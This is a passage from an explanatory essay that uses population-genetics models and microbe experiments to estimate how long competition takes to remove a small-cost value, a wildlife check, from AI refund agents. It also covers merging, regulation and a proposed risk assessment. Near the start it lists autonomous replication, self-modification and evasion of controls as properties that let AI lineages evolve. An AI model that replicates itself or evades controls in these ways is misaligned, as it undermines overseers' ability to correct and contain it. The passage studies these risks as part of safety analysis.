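An outsider usually can't tell which of these rounds are taking place. Rana and Singh propose that developers and regulators add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI systems. The assessor would look at five properties of the whole system, including the software around the model:

- whether it can replicate or create new instances on its own;
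- whether prompts, memories, adapters (small add-on sets of parameters), tools, code or policies persist in a heritable form;
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or modifying itself;
- whether rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance or the evasion of controls create selection pressure;
- whether it can act on its environment through browsers, cloud services, robots or an institution's procedures.

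Heritable persistence, variation and selection pressure correspond closely to the three conditions for a round. Autonomous replication and access to the environment affect how far a lineage could spread without human help. The assessment would therefore help to identify systems in which selection can happen, but it wouldn't measure how fast. Two systems could have all five properties even if one went through a round every hour and the other went through one a year. The list also leaves out the size of s, which an assessor would need in order to say which costs were likely to disappear.

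Rana and Singh's proposal for lineage records comes closer to providing a count of rounds. Developers of high-impact agentic systems would keep a history of prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, model merges, reward models and deployment settings. Rana and Singh would also tie release decisions to explicit limits, including bans on unsupervised self-deployment and on systems that acquire cloud computing by themselves.

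If developers also recorded how much work each version handled, an analyst could see when agents with and without a given trait had run side by side, and whether those without it had taken on a larger share of the work. With enough such comparisons between otherwise similar versions, the analyst could estimate the number of rounds and how much of a disadvantage the trait was in each round.

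## Why can many rounds pass and leave a small cost in place?

Removing a 1% cost takes 914 rounds only if every round changes the systems' shares by the amount the cost implies. Two things can prevent that even if conditions never change. When there are few competitors, chance changes the shares more than a small cost does. A small cost can also spread because it happens to be in the same system as a large advantage.

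### Chance among a few competitors

Biologists use the word *drift* for changes in shares that happen by chance. Suppose ten refund agents share a market and only one of them runs the wildlife check. If the check cost nothing, each agent's line would be equally likely to displace the others eventually, so the line with the check would take over one time in ten.

The population geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how selection changes this chance. Barrett, M'Gonigle and Otto (2006), in *The Distribution of Beneficial Mutant Effects Under Strong Selection*, give his formula for a single new variant among N competitors:

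chance of taking over ≈ (1 − e^(−2a)) / (1 − e^(−2Na))

Here a is the newcomer's relative advantage, so a 1% cost means a = −0.01.

| Competitors (N) | Chance of taking over if the check is free | Chance if it costs 1% | Second chance as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.1% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.32% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 4 in 100 billion | about 4 in 100 million |

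Good and Desai (2014), in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations*, explain this pattern by comparing how long selection and chance take to act. Selection removes a cost of size s in roughly 1/s rounds, whereas chance takes a number of rounds proportional to N, the number of competitors, to spread a variant through the whole population. With ten competitors, chance does this in tens of rounds, before selection has had much effect on a 1% cost. The usual rule is that chance dominates when s is well below 1/N, which is 10% for ten competitors and 0.1% for a thousand.

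Drift also makes it harder to remove a cost that everyone already carries. If all ten agents run the check and one company drops it, the lean agent has a 10.9% chance of taking over the market, barely more than the 10% it would have with no advantage. If companies add the check as often as they drop it, and each change spreads or dies out before the next, the whole market carries the check about 46% of the time in the long run. That figure falls to 12% with a hundred competitors and to practically zero with a thousand. More rounds don't change these percentages, because the check can still spread again by luck after selection removes it.

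### Which competitors count?

The relevant N is the *effective* number of competitors, which can be far smaller than the actual number. Uecker and Hermisson measure the strength of drift as one divided by this effective number. In their model, drift grows stronger as individuals appear, disappear and replace one another more often. Drift would also grow stronger if shops kept switching refund agents for no particular reason.

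Very uneven success also lowers the effective number of competitors. Suppose that in each round of a market of 1,000 agents, ten agents chosen largely by luck supply a hundred copies each and the rest supply none. Shares then fluctuate about as much as they would among ten agents. Laufer and colleagues found that model families on Hugging Face vary widely in size, so its 1.86 million models may likewise amount to a smaller number of effective competitors.

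For AI systems, N depends on who can drop the trait. If the wildlife check is a line in a prompt, every shop can keep or delete it, and N may be in the thousands. If the concern for wildlife is in a frontier model's parameters, all the shops using that model have it. Their purchases still affect how well the model's developer does, but N is closer to the number of frontier developers. With ten developers, chance has much more influence than selection on whether a trait with a 1% cost survives.

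Kimura's formula assumes that everything unrelated to the check varies randomly and independently from round to round. But a developer's good or bad fortune lasts longer than one round. A company with a much better model can grow for many rounds, and the model's other traits spread as the company grows, even those with a small cost.

### Small costs that travel with large gains

*Bundling* is the copying of a small cost together with a larger advantage in the same system. Biologists call it hitchhiking. For example, a refund agent might have a new planning method that makes it 20% better than its lean rivals, but also run the wildlife check, which makes it 1% worse. Its net advantage is 18.8%. Starting from 1% of the market, it reaches 99% in about 53 rounds, compared with 50 without the check, and by then nearly every agent runs the check.

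After that, selection can remove the check only if someone produces an agent that has the new planner but not the check. Selection won't bring back the old lean agents, because they do about 16% worse than the agents that displaced them.

Good and Desai calculated how often costs spread this way when individuals can't exchange traits. An improvement may arise in an individual that already carries the cost, or the cost may appear in the improved line while that line is still rare. Either way, the cost can spread through the whole population only if it is smaller than the gain. Their rule resembles the one for drift but uses a different length of time. Selection barely affects a cost well below 1/T, where T is roughly the number of rounds before one individual's line is set to become the ancestor of the whole population. When improvements are rare, T is the average wait between those that succeed.

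In a market of a million refund agents, a 20% improvement might take over once every 1,000 rounds. By Good and Desai's formula, new variants with a 1% cost would then take over about 9% as often as variants with no cost, and those with a 0.1% cost about half as often. Variants with either cost would almost never take over by drift alone in a population this large.

A larger population weakens drift, but it also finds improvements more often, which shortens T and raises the largest cost that can spread despite selection. Size therefore gives less protection against small costs than the drift formula suggests. Frontier models may be an extreme case. Epoch AI's index had a new leader about every seven weeks, and if each change of lead is both a round and a substantial improvement, T is only a few rounds. Good and Desai's approximations assume far more competitors than that industry has, but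 selection could hardly change the share of models with a 1% overhead in so short a time. Whether the overhead persisted would depend on which values the next leading model happened to have.

Bundling can also speed up the loss of a cost. If the 20% improvement arises in a lean agent, one without the check, the check disappears in about 50 rounds instead of hundreds. The improvement that takes over comes from a lean agent about 51% of the time when half the agents are lean, but nearly always comes from an agent with the check when only one in a hundred is lean. Bundling therefore tends to preserve whichever variant is already common, and would most help preserve a value that every leading model shares.

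Experiments with microbes have given different results on how often harmful mutations spread this way. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* reviews two studies of yeast. In one, asexual lines became significantly less fit than sexual ones, which the researchers attributed to harmful hitchhikers. In the other, only about 3% of hitchhiking mutations were significantly harmful, and just one of 116 reduced fitness by more than 1%. The results could both be right, because the paper estimates that about 88% of all mutations reduce fitness by less than 1%, which is too little for most assays to detect one mutation at a time but considerable when added together. An overhead of a fraction of a percent in an AI system could escape notice in the same way.

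### When improvements compete

Several improvements may be spreading at once. If one company releases a refund agent with a better planner and another releases one with a better memory, at most one of them can take over unless someone combines the two improvements. Biologists call this competition *clonal interference*. Barrett and colleagues simulated it in populations of up to ten million and found that, when new mutations are plentiful, only the fittest of the competing mutations takes over.

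A 1% saving spreads so slowly that a larger improvement can overtake it. Lean agents with 1% of the market need 457 rounds to reach half of it. If an agent with the check and a 20% better planner appears during that time, its type can grow from one agent in ten thousand to half the market in a little over 50 rounds. The lean agents then lose share along with the others that lack the better planner, even though they keep their advantage over otherwise identical agents.

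Losses of this kind are common in the laboratory. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks Is the Major Adaptive Strategy in a Constant Environment* tracked mutations through three evolution experiments. Of the mutations that became common enough to detect, 63% later declined, and 36% had died out by the end. According to *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference*, theory predicts stronger interference in larger populations and at higher mutation rates, because more improvements then arise at the same time.

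Interference also sets a lower limit on the differences that selection can act on, an effect that Schiffels, Szöllősi and colleagues call "emergent neutrality" (*Emergent Neutrality in Adaptive Asexual Evolution*, 2011). Good and Desai simulated a population of ten million in which one copy in 100,000 gains an improvement worth 1%. Their formula puts T at about 690 rounds, so traits with costs well below 0.14% spread almost as freely as harmless ones. The drift rule alone would put the limit at 0.00001%.

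### Taking systems apart

All of this assumes that a gain and a cost in the same system stay together, but engineers can take AI systems apart. They can move a planner from one agent to another, leave out a tool, or rebuild a rival's method in their own software. Sex has a comparable effect in organisms. *Recombination* shuffles the genes of two parents, so some offspring inherit the useful gene without the harmful one.

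*Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes a yeast experiment that tested this. Significantly harmful mutations took over in populations without recombination. Where recombination occurred, it separated these mutations from the beneficial ones, and selection removed them. The yeast had sex only once every 90 generations, so recombination didn't have to be constant. But there is a limit. Neher and Shraiman (2011) note in *Genetic Draft and Quasi-Neutrality in Large Facultatively Sexual Populations* that traits under selection disturb one another strongly when recombination is rare.

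Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, followed a gene variant that raises the mutation rate and directly lowers fitness by a large amount. It spread in every asexual population of yeast with two sets of chromosomes, in some cases to nearly all cells within 150 generations. In the matching sexual populations, it declined towards extinction. It also declined in asexual yeast with a single set of chromosomes, so asexual reproduction alone wasn't enough for it to spread. The variant produces some of the beneficial mutations it is inherited with, an advantage the wildlife check doesn't have.

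If the check is a line in a prompt or part of an adapter, engineers can separate it from the planner in minutes. Distillation may also drop the check by accident. If a company reads about a new planner and builds its own version, that version may never have included the check.

Separating the check from the new planner doesn't by itself remove the check. It produces an agent with the new planner and no check, but that agent still has only a 1% advantage. If it starts at 1% of the market, selection takes the full 914 rounds to remove the check.

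A delay in transferring the planner also matters. If a lean agent gets the planner 20 rounds after a single agent with the check did, the line with the check is by then about 31 times as large, and the lean line needs about 340 rounds to catch up. Each round of delay means about 17 more rounds of selection to catch up. When the next improvement arrives, someone must transfer it promptly too.

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection is weaker when AI developers share improvements across lineages. Sharing does weaken selection between whole systems, since a company soon loses the advantage its planner gave it. But once every system has the planner, the remaining differences, which may include a 1% overhead, matter more. Sharing can therefore make selection better at removing small costs.

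Model merging is the closest equivalent to recombination for a model's parameters. It combines several fine-tuned versions of a model without further training. In a method called Task Arithmetic, engineers subtract the base model's parameters from those of each version, add up the differences, and add the total to the base model's parameters.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merging on model versions that their developers had not designed to be merged. The study took four open-weight base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, merged them in groups of two to twelve with six methods, and ran the results on 16 benchmarks. Only Task Arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably beat both the base model and the individual versions. Its average gain was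 generally below 1%, so current merging would rarely transfer a 20% advantage from one agent to another.

Merges also have side effects that can hide a small cost. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes cases in which the source models' abilities interfere destructively, and says a merged model's confidence may become less reliable even when its accuracy doesn't drop. If a merge changes performance by a percent or so in either direction, a buyer can't easily tell whether the merge also saved 1% by losing the check.

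A concern that comes from the base model is harder still to remove by merging. Task Arithmetic adds the differences back to the base parameters, so a trait that all the versions share survives unless the differences happen to cancel it. Engineers can also subtract a difference to make a model forget a task, but to remove the concern for wildlife this way, they would first have to isolate the parameter change that produces it. Hitit and colleagues only added differences, so their results don't show how well subtraction removes one trait without affecting others.

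Models built on different base models are harder to merge because engineers must match up their internal units. Rival developers usually train their own base models and rarely have access to each other's parameters. So a company that wants a rival's gains without the rival's overhead must rely mainly on distillation or on rebuilding the method.

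## What happens if conditions change before the cost is gone?

A regulator might enforce a wildlife protection rule in some periods and neglect it in others. During neglect, refund agents with the wildlife check lose 6% per round relative to lean agents. During enforcement, shops pay fines for the harm their lean agents do, so agents with the check gain 4% per round. If the two conditions are equally common, agents with the check lose an average of 1% per round. The check may still disappear much sooner or much later than it would if they lost 1% in every round.

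In a population too large for chance to matter, the right average is geometric, because the odds multiply from round to round (Song and Zhang, 2023, *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift*). A variant that gains 10% in one round and loses 10% in the next ends up slightly behind, because the two rounds multiply its odds by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Adding up changes in log-odds accounts for this. The 6% loss and 4% gain above are a fall of 0.06 and a rise of 0.04 in log-odds per round, so the average fall is 0.01.

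### Three speeds of change

How well the average predicts a variant's fate depends on how long each epoch lasts. McEnany and Good (2026) distinguish three regimes in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*.

When conditions change fast, each epoch ends before selection has shifted the shares much, and the fluctuations cancel out. With epochs of two rounds, the log-odds of the wildlife check fall by 0.12, rise by 0.08 and fall again. The check's share follows the average and drops from 99% to 1% in about 919 rounds. (A steady 1% loss of copies takes 914 rounds because it lowers the log-odds by slightly more than 0.01 per round.)

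When conditions change slowly, a single epoch decides which agents survive. At a cost of 6%, agents with the check fall from 99% of the market to 1% in 153 rounds, so 200 rounds of neglect are enough to remove the check. If the market instead starts with 200 rounds of enforcement, the lean agents shrink from one in a hundred to about one in 300,000, and most markets would have none left. The average cost is the same in both cases. McEnany and Good note that when conditions change this slowly, variants accumulate drawbacks almost as if they were harmless, because the drawbacks take effect only after the variants have taken over.

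Between these extremes, market shares swing widely, but no single epoch determines the outcome. The table shows the check's market share over alternating epochs of 100 rounds, starting at 99%.

| Rounds completed | Epoch just ended | Share with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | neglect | 20% |
| 200 | enforcement | 93% |
| 300 | neglect | 3% |
| 400 | enforcement | 64% |
| 500 | neglect | 0.4% |
| 600 | enforcement | 20% |

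The share of agents with the check first falls below 1% after about 487 rounds, roughly half the time the average implies. An observer who stopped counting there would conclude that the check was gone, but by round 600 one agent in five would have it again. The share isn't below 1% at the end of a period of enforcement until round 1,000. In a market of 200 agents, though, the 0.4% share at round 500 is less than one agent, so the check would probably have disappeared for good at that point.

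### How many rounds does the average need?

Real conditions rarely alternate on schedule. If the regulator's enforcement of the rule varies randomly from one epoch to the next, a run of favorable epochs can keep the check common for a long time. We can calculate how many rounds it takes for the average cost to outweigh the effect of chance.

Let m be the average cost per round, d the standard deviation of the cost between epochs, and k the number of rounds in an epoch.

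1. After T rounds, the log-odds have fallen by mT on average.
2. The cost in one epoch typically differs from the average by d, and the difference lasts for k rounds, so one epoch typically moves the log-odds kd away from their expected path.
3. T rounds contain T/k epochs. If the epochs are independent, their variances add up to (T/k) × (kd)², which equals d²kT. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of this, d√(kT).
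4. The average fall, mT, is larger than this spread once T is greater than d²k/m².

In the example, m is 1%, and d is 5% because the 6% cost and the 4% gain are each five percentage points from the average. With epochs of eight rounds, the threshold is 0.0025 × 8 / 0.0001 = 200 rounds, or 25 epochs. At that point the expected fall in log-odds and its spread are both 2, so the check still has roughly one chance in six of being more common than at the start.

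After 919 rounds, the expected fall in the check's log-odds is 9.2, which takes its share from 99% to 1%, and the standard deviation is 4.3. The expected fall is more than twice the standard deviation, but the time it will take to remove the check is still very uncertain. If the result is one standard deviation better for the check than expected, 42% of agents still have it. If it is one standard deviation worse, about one agent in 7,000 does. There is about a one in seven chance that most agents still have the check. It would take about 2,270 rounds to be about 98% sure that its share is below 1%.

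Fluctuations obscure small costs more than large ones. Halving the average cost doubles the expected length of the purge, but it quadruples the number of rounds the average needs to outweigh luck. With d at 5% and k at eight rounds, the figures are:

| Average cost (m) | Rounds for the average to outweigh luck | Expected rounds from 99% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 460 |
| 1% | 200 | 919 |
| 0.2% | 5,000 | 4,595 |
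| 0.1% | 20,000 | 9,190 |

For costs below about 0.2%, luck still outweighs the average when the purge should be complete.

The threshold also grows in proportion to the length of an epoch. For a 1% cost, epochs of 80 rounds would raise it from 200 to 2,000 rounds. If one lax regulator tends to follow another, several epochs in a row act like one long epoch, which also raises the threshold. If lax and strict regulators always alternate, the threshold falls, because each gain offsets the loss before it and the spread stops growing. Only changes in the *relative* cost count towards d, so a boom that doubles every refund agent's sales has no effect.

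Applying the test requires estimates of m, d and k. Rescan, Grulois and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment* that biologists have few measurements of such quantities.

### Taking over by a random walk

The averaging test leaves out the chance events that determine whether a single new agent's line survives. *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment* (Danino and Shnerb, 2017) includes both these events and random changes in conditions. In its model, the population has a fixed size N, and a new variant's advantage switches at random between two values. The model follows one copy of the variant until its descendants have died out or replaced the rest of the population.

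When the average dominates, a successful variant takes over in about 2 ln N / m rounds, where m is now the size of its average advantage. Its log-odds have to rise by about 2 ln N for it to go from one copy among N to all but one. A lean agent with an average advantage of 1% in a market of a million needs about 2,760 rounds.

When the average advantage is zero, the log-odds take a random walk. Danino and Shnerb measure the strength of the fluctuations by g, which is d²k/2 in the notation above, where k is the average length of an epoch. A variant that succeeds by luck takes over in about 2/(3g) × (ln gN)² rounds. With d at 5% and k at eight rounds, g is 0.01, and the takeover takes about 5,700 rounds in a market of a million. In steady conditions, drift alone would take on the order of a million rounds. *The Impact of Environmental Fluctuations on Evolutionary Fitness Functions* (2015) also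 reports that variants with no average advantage can take over much faster than expected when conditions fluctuate. This is because a good epoch multiplies all of a variant's copies at once, whereas chance in steady conditions acts on each copy separately.

Fluctuations also change which variants take over. Danino and Shnerb's formulas, which are approximations for large populations, give these chances for a single new agent in a market of a million:

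| Average effect per round | Chance in steady conditions | Chance with the fluctuations above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% advantage | 10 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 |
| none | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% cost | practically none | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| 1% cost | practically none | 1 in 10 billion |

(The 0.1% advantage gives a chance of about s rather than Haldane's 2s because reproduction is more random in this model.)

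With fluctuations of this size, a check that costs 0.1% on average takes over about 190 times as often as a costless check does in a steady market. If companies again add the check as often as they drop it, one change at a time, the whole market carries it about 14% of the time in the long run. If the cost were a steady 0.1%, that figure would be practically zero. A check that costs 1% on average has almost no chance of taking over, even with these fluctuations.

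Danino and Shnerb also calculate how many agents must have a favoured variant before its average advantage is enough to spread it through the rest of the market. When conditions change, a variant with an average advantage of 1% needs about 170 agents, compared with 100 in steady conditions. If the advantage is only 0.1%, changing conditions raise the number from 1,000 to 2.2 million, which is more agents than the whole market contains.

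Danino and Shnerb's condition for the average to dominate agrees with the averaging test. Replacing T in the test with the takeover time, 2 ln N / m, gives m × ln N / g > 1. Their condition has ln(gN) instead of ln N, which makes little difference in a very large population. In a market of a million with these fluctuations, the average dominates for advantages above roughly 0.11%.

The formulas no longer apply when an epoch is long enough for a variant to take over before it ends. In a market of a million, a lean agent with a 6% advantage during neglect takes over in about 230 rounds.

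### Harmful on average, but still successful

Cvijovic, Good and colleagues (2015), in *Fate of a mutation in a fluctuating environment*, found that a variant's average effect doesn't necessarily determine whether it takes over, even when the variant lasts through many changes in conditions. In a wide range of cases, selection did not separate variants that were substantially helpful on average from variants that were substantially harmful. Some variants with a strongly harmful average effect were more likely to take over than variants that were always neutral or always beneficial.

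This can happen in a small market with long epochs, such as one with 1,000 lean agents, epochs of 400 rounds, and one new agent with the check. If the new agent appears during enforcement, its 4% advantage gives its line about an 8% chance of surviving the early rounds. A surviving line needs at most about 345 rounds to replace all the lean agents, so it has time to take over before the check becomes a cost again if the new agent appears in the first 50 rounds of enforcement. The new agent has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in that window, which makes its overall chance of success at least 0.5%. Although the check has an average cost of 1%, it succeeds more often than a variant with no effect, which would succeed 0.1% of the time, or one with a constant advantage of 0.2%, which would succeed about 0.4% of the time.

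Once the last lean agent is gone, the lean variant can't return unless someone removes the check again. The new lean agent then has to survive its own early rounds of selection.

Changing conditions can also eliminate a costly trait that is useful on average. Even if the check were beneficial on average, lean agents could replace every agent that has it during a long initial period without enforcement. Cvijovic and colleagues suggest that populations may often have difficulty keeping traits suited to particular conditions, even when losing them lowers average success.

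Average fitness also fails to predict the outcome in one of Song and Zhang's simulations, where a new variant took over a population of 1,000 with a geometric mean fitness of only 0.9936. Fitness is measured relative to the rival, so an average below 1 implies that the variant should have declined. The variant had a 1% advantage while its share was below 99% and a 10% disadvantage above that. The average implies that it spent about one generation in seven at a disadvantage, but in those generations so few rivals remained that chance had more influence than selection, and the variant could still win. Its fitness changed with its own share rather than with external conditions, but the same reasoning applies to an environmental change that comes when the rival is nearly extinct.

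The order of good and bad rounds also matters when chance plays a part. Song and Zhang simulated a variant that started at half of a population of 1,000. Its fitness was 5/6 for several generations, then 6/5 for the same number, so its geometric mean fitness was 1. The variant still ended below half on average over 500,000 simulations, and the shortfall grew as the bad and good stretches became longer. Alternating the good and bad generations reduced it. Song and Zhang propose replacing the geometric mean with an "effective fitness", based on how much selection is expected to change the variant's share in each generation. This measure gives little weight to rounds when one variant is nearly extinct.

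Other models produce similar departures from the average under special conditions. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, studied cases in which a variant's success depends on how common its rivals are. Switching between two environments could give the variant a better chance of taking over than either environment alone. In *Noncovarying storage effect*, a variant with a geometric mean fitness below 1 can spread while rare if part of the population has a refuge where numbers fluctuate less and the variant does well when the population outside the refuge is large. Among refund agents, a refuge might be a group of shops with stable business that keep their agents through booms and slumps.

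### When many improvements compete

All these calculations cover only one difference at a time. McEnany and Good ask what happens when a population is also producing many other improvements, a situation called clonal interference. They compare *generalists*, improvements that help equally in both of two environments, with *specialists*, which help more in one environment than in the other. For refund agents, a generalist might be a planner that gives a 3% advantage all the time. A specialist might give a 13% advantage during enforcement and a 7% disadvantage during neglect, which also averages to a 3% advantage.

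McEnany and Good simulated a population of ten billion whose environment switched every 100 generations. Specialist and generalist improvements arose equally often and gave the same average advantage of 3%, but specialists could be 10 to 100 times as likely as generalists to take over. Successful specialists typically lived through several changes of environment rather than taking over within one favourable period.

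The mechanism depends on lineages competing to produce further improvements. In so large a population, rivals keep improving, so a lineage lasts only if it acquires more improvements before they overtake it. A specialist that appears at the start of a favourable epoch multiplies quickly, so one of its descendants acquires the next improvement sooner. That descendant starts further ahead, multiplies faster and produces another improved descendant sooner still. By the time conditions become unfavourable to the original specialist, its descendants have a lead that continues to grow.

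A specialist that appears at the start of a favourable epoch gets an early boost, while one that appears at the start of an unfavourable epoch falls behind in the same way. These effects don't cancel out, because even a slight boost greatly increases a variant's chance of taking over. Most new improvements arise in individuals too far behind the leaders to win. The boost lets a well-timed specialist win from a slightly worse starting position, and such positions are far more common than good ones.

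For specialists that are rare in a strictly alternating environment, McEnany and Good derive an approximate formula:

ln(specialist's chance / generalist's chance) ≈ dk/2 − ln(dk)

Here d is half the difference between the specialist's effects in the two environments, and k is the length of an epoch. For the 13% and −7% planner with epochs of 100 rounds, dk is 10 and the specialist is about 15 times as likely to take over. If epochs vary randomly in length, that likelihood can rise by another factor of ten or more, because a lineage that happens to get a long favourable epoch early benefits for many generations.

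Successful lineages also tended to acquire specialist improvements suited to the *next* environment. From about halfway through an epoch, the best improvement to acquire was one that would help after the switch, and the lineages that survived were those that had acquired such improvements by chance. This usually sped up adaptation. But specialists could also displace generalists whose average advantage was higher, and then the population improved more slowly in the long run.

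The specialist's advantage disappears when the environment changes too fast for one epoch to make a difference. McEnany and Good treat the advantage as negligible when dk is below 2.25. With the regulator's 5-point swings, epochs would have to last at least 45 rounds to reach that threshold, and epochs of eight rounds give a dk of only 0.4.

It also disappears when improvements are scarce and spread one at a time. *Predicting the prevalence of genetic trade-offs among adaptive substitutions* (Connallon, Czuppon and colleagues, 2025) models that case in environments that alternate every generation. Trade-offs were less common among beneficial variants that became established than among new ones. A variant with a trade-off loses in one environment part of what it gains in the other, so chance is more likely to eliminate it while it is rare. The difference was smaller in growing populations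 and larger in shrinking ones. In the model in *The Impact of Environmental Fluctuations on Evolutionary Fitness Functions*, being less sensitive to the environment can even make up for a large disadvantage in average reproduction.

McEnany and Good's simulated specialists were all beneficial on average, so the factor of 10 to 100 doesn't apply to a wildlife check with an average cost of 1%. The mechanism also doesn't help a check that costs exactly 1% in every epoch, because that check never has a favourable epoch in which to spread.

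Their model also leaves out recombination, and they call this omission a key limitation. A specialist benefits from later improvements only because they stay in its own lineage. If engineers can copy those improvements into a rival system as soon as they appear, the specialist loses its lead, and whether it survives again depends mainly on its own effects.

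## What have experiments in changing environments found?

Applying the averaging test requires knowing a variant's average cost or advantage, how much it varies and how long each epoch lasts. Rescan and colleagues set the epoch length and estimated the other two in an experiment with *Dunaliella salina*, a salt-tolerant, single-celled alga. Two strains, A and C, competed for about 130 days, or 100 generations. Twice a week, for a total of 37 transfers, a robot moved 15% of every culture into fresh medium and adjusted the salinity.

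Some cultures were kept at a constant salinity of 0.8, 2.4 or 3.2 moles per litre. The others followed 138 series of random salinities with an average of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1. (Rescan and colleagues give 138 in their results, but the numbers in their methods add up to 156.) The series differed in autocorrelation, a measure of how closely each salinity depended on the one before. Salinity changed gradually when autocorrelation was 0.9. At zero, each value was unrelated to the last, and at −0.5, high salinities tended to follow low ones.

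The selection coefficients in this experiment are changes in log-odds per *day*. A generation took about 1.3 days, so the change per generation is about 1.3 times as large. The fitted model gives strain C these average advantages:

| Salinity | Advantage per day | Advantage per generation |
|---|---|---|
| constant at 2.4 | 0.093 | 0.12 |
| fluctuating, autocorrelation 0.9 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| fluctuating, autocorrelation 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.038 | 0.05 |
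| fluctuating, autocorrelation 0 | 0.016 | 0.02 |

Fluctuation can lower strain C's average gain because high salinity reduces the gain more than low salinity raises it. On the curve that Rescan and colleagues fitted to the constant cultures, C gains 0.157 per day at a salinity of 1.4 and 0.093 at 2.4, but loses 0.042 at 3.4. If a culture spends half its time at 1.4 and half at 3.4, its average salinity is 2.4, but C gains an average of only 0.057 per day. The curve also predicts an average of 0.057 across all the fluctuating cultures, and the measured average did not differ significantly from that.

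The curve can't explain why the fluctuating cultures differed from one another, because autocorrelation changes the order of the salinities but not how often each occurs. Rescan and colleagues conclude that past salinity affects how well the algae grow now. In this species, the glycerol that cells store against salt stress carries some of that effect from one generation to the next.

### How much did chance matter?

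Fluctuating salinity also made the outcome much harder to predict. The variance of the daily selection coefficient was 0.0196 in the constant cultures and 0.129 in the fluctuating ones, about 6.6 times as high. Rescan and colleagues fitted a single variance to all the fluctuating cultures because models that let the variance depend on autocorrelation did not converge.

These estimates can be used directly in the averaging test, with each epoch being the three or four days between transfers. The appropriate average epoch length is about 3.6 days. At a constant salinity of 2.4, strain C's average advantage outweighs chance after about eight days. In the fluctuating cultures, where its advantage averages about 0.045 per day across the four levels of autocorrelation, this takes about 230 days, which is longer than the experiment. With the same variance, an advantage of 0.01 per day would take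 about 4,600 days to outweigh chance, although a rival would be expected to fall from 99% to 1% in only 919 days.

Measurements in constant environments did not predict this. From the fitted curve, Rescan and colleagues predicted that salinity changes would produce a variance of 0.012. Even after they added the variance already present in constant cultures, the prediction was less than a quarter of the variance they measured. They suggest that salinity changes caused large swings in population size, which would have strengthened drift. They also tried to predict selection from how fast each strain grew alone. These predictions were reasonably accurate in constant salinity, but they wrongly implied that fluctuation would leave the average advantage unchanged.

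A company could make the same mistake with refund agents. Suppose it measured the cost of the wildlife check at several fixed levels of enforcement and combined the results with a record of how often each level occurred. It might get the average cost right and still be far too confident about when the check would disappear.

### Yeast in rotating environments

In the algae experiment, two existing strains competed. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy conceals molecular adaptations in changing environments*, instead studied which new mutations accumulate as a population evolves. "Antagonistic pleiotropy" refers to mutations that help in one environment and harm in another, like the wildlife check under changing enforcement.

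Biologists look for signs of selection by comparing two kinds of mutation. Nonsynonymous mutations change an amino acid in a protein, while synonymous mutations leave the protein the same and so usually have little effect. Biologists divide the rate at which nonsynonymous mutations accumulate by the rate for synonymous ones, after adjusting for how many of each kind are possible. A ratio above 1 suggests that selection is spreading protein changes, and a ratio below 1 suggests that it is mostly removing them. Laboratory populations in constant conditions typically have ratios above 1, but comparisons of natural genomes almost always give ratios below 1.

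Chen and Zhang let yeast evolve for 1,120 generations. They kept some populations in one of ten constant environments, with 12 replicates in each, and rotated others through one of two sets of five conditions, at one of three frequencies. In the first set, mutations that helped in one condition tended to harm in another, while in the second, mutations tended to have effects in the same direction across conditions. The ratio was lower in populations rotated through the first set. This fits the explanation that when conditions change, selection starts to remove mutations it had been spreading.

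The second set is a control. Chen and Zhang found the signal in only one of the two sets, so changing the medium is not enough by itself to stop selection from accumulating useful mutations. The ratio pools many mutations, so it doesn't measure how much any one of them reduced fitness or how many generations selection took to remove it.

In *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether the result was common. They evolved yeast for 800 generations in ten changing environments, each made up of ten media, with 12 replicate populations per environment. They compared these with constant-environment populations from *The loci of environmental adaptation in a model eukaryote*, an experiment with 3,024 populations in 252 environments. Those populations all came from one strain that had already spent 600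 generations adapting to the base medium, so later mutations were more likely to be responses to the particular ingredients in each environment.

Song and colleagues counted a mutation as beneficial if the same gene had mutated in at least two of the 12 replicates. Their simulations of random mutations implied that about 10% of the mutations counted this way were not beneficial. A smaller fraction of mutations was beneficial in changing environments than in constant ones. The difference was significant in five of the ten environments taken separately, and they relied on a combined analysis for the overall result. They also reported signs of reversed effects in at least nine of the ten. One reviewer summarised the ratios of nonsynonymous to synonymous change as roughly 0.8 to 1.8 in changing environments and 1.5 to 2 in constant ones.

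### From measured benefits to a model of natural evolution

The yeast experiment was part of a larger argument about why so few beneficial mutations seem to spread in nature. Song and colleagues first reanalysed four existing datasets from deep mutational scans, in which researchers make many mutations in a gene and measure how each affects growth. From these datasets, one of which covered 21 genes, they estimated that more than 1% of amino-acid-changing mutations are beneficial.

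Even that share matters in a large population, because beneficial mutations are much more likely to take over than mutations with no effect. By Haldane's figure, a new mutation with a 1% benefit takes over about 2% of the time. In a population of ten million, the effective size Song and colleagues mainly used for yeast, a mutation with no effect takes over about once in ten million tries. The beneficial mutation is therefore about 200,000 times as likely to succeed. If conditions stayed the same, beneficial mutations would account for nearly all successful ones, and the ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous change would be in the thousands or higher, far above the ratio in natural genomes.

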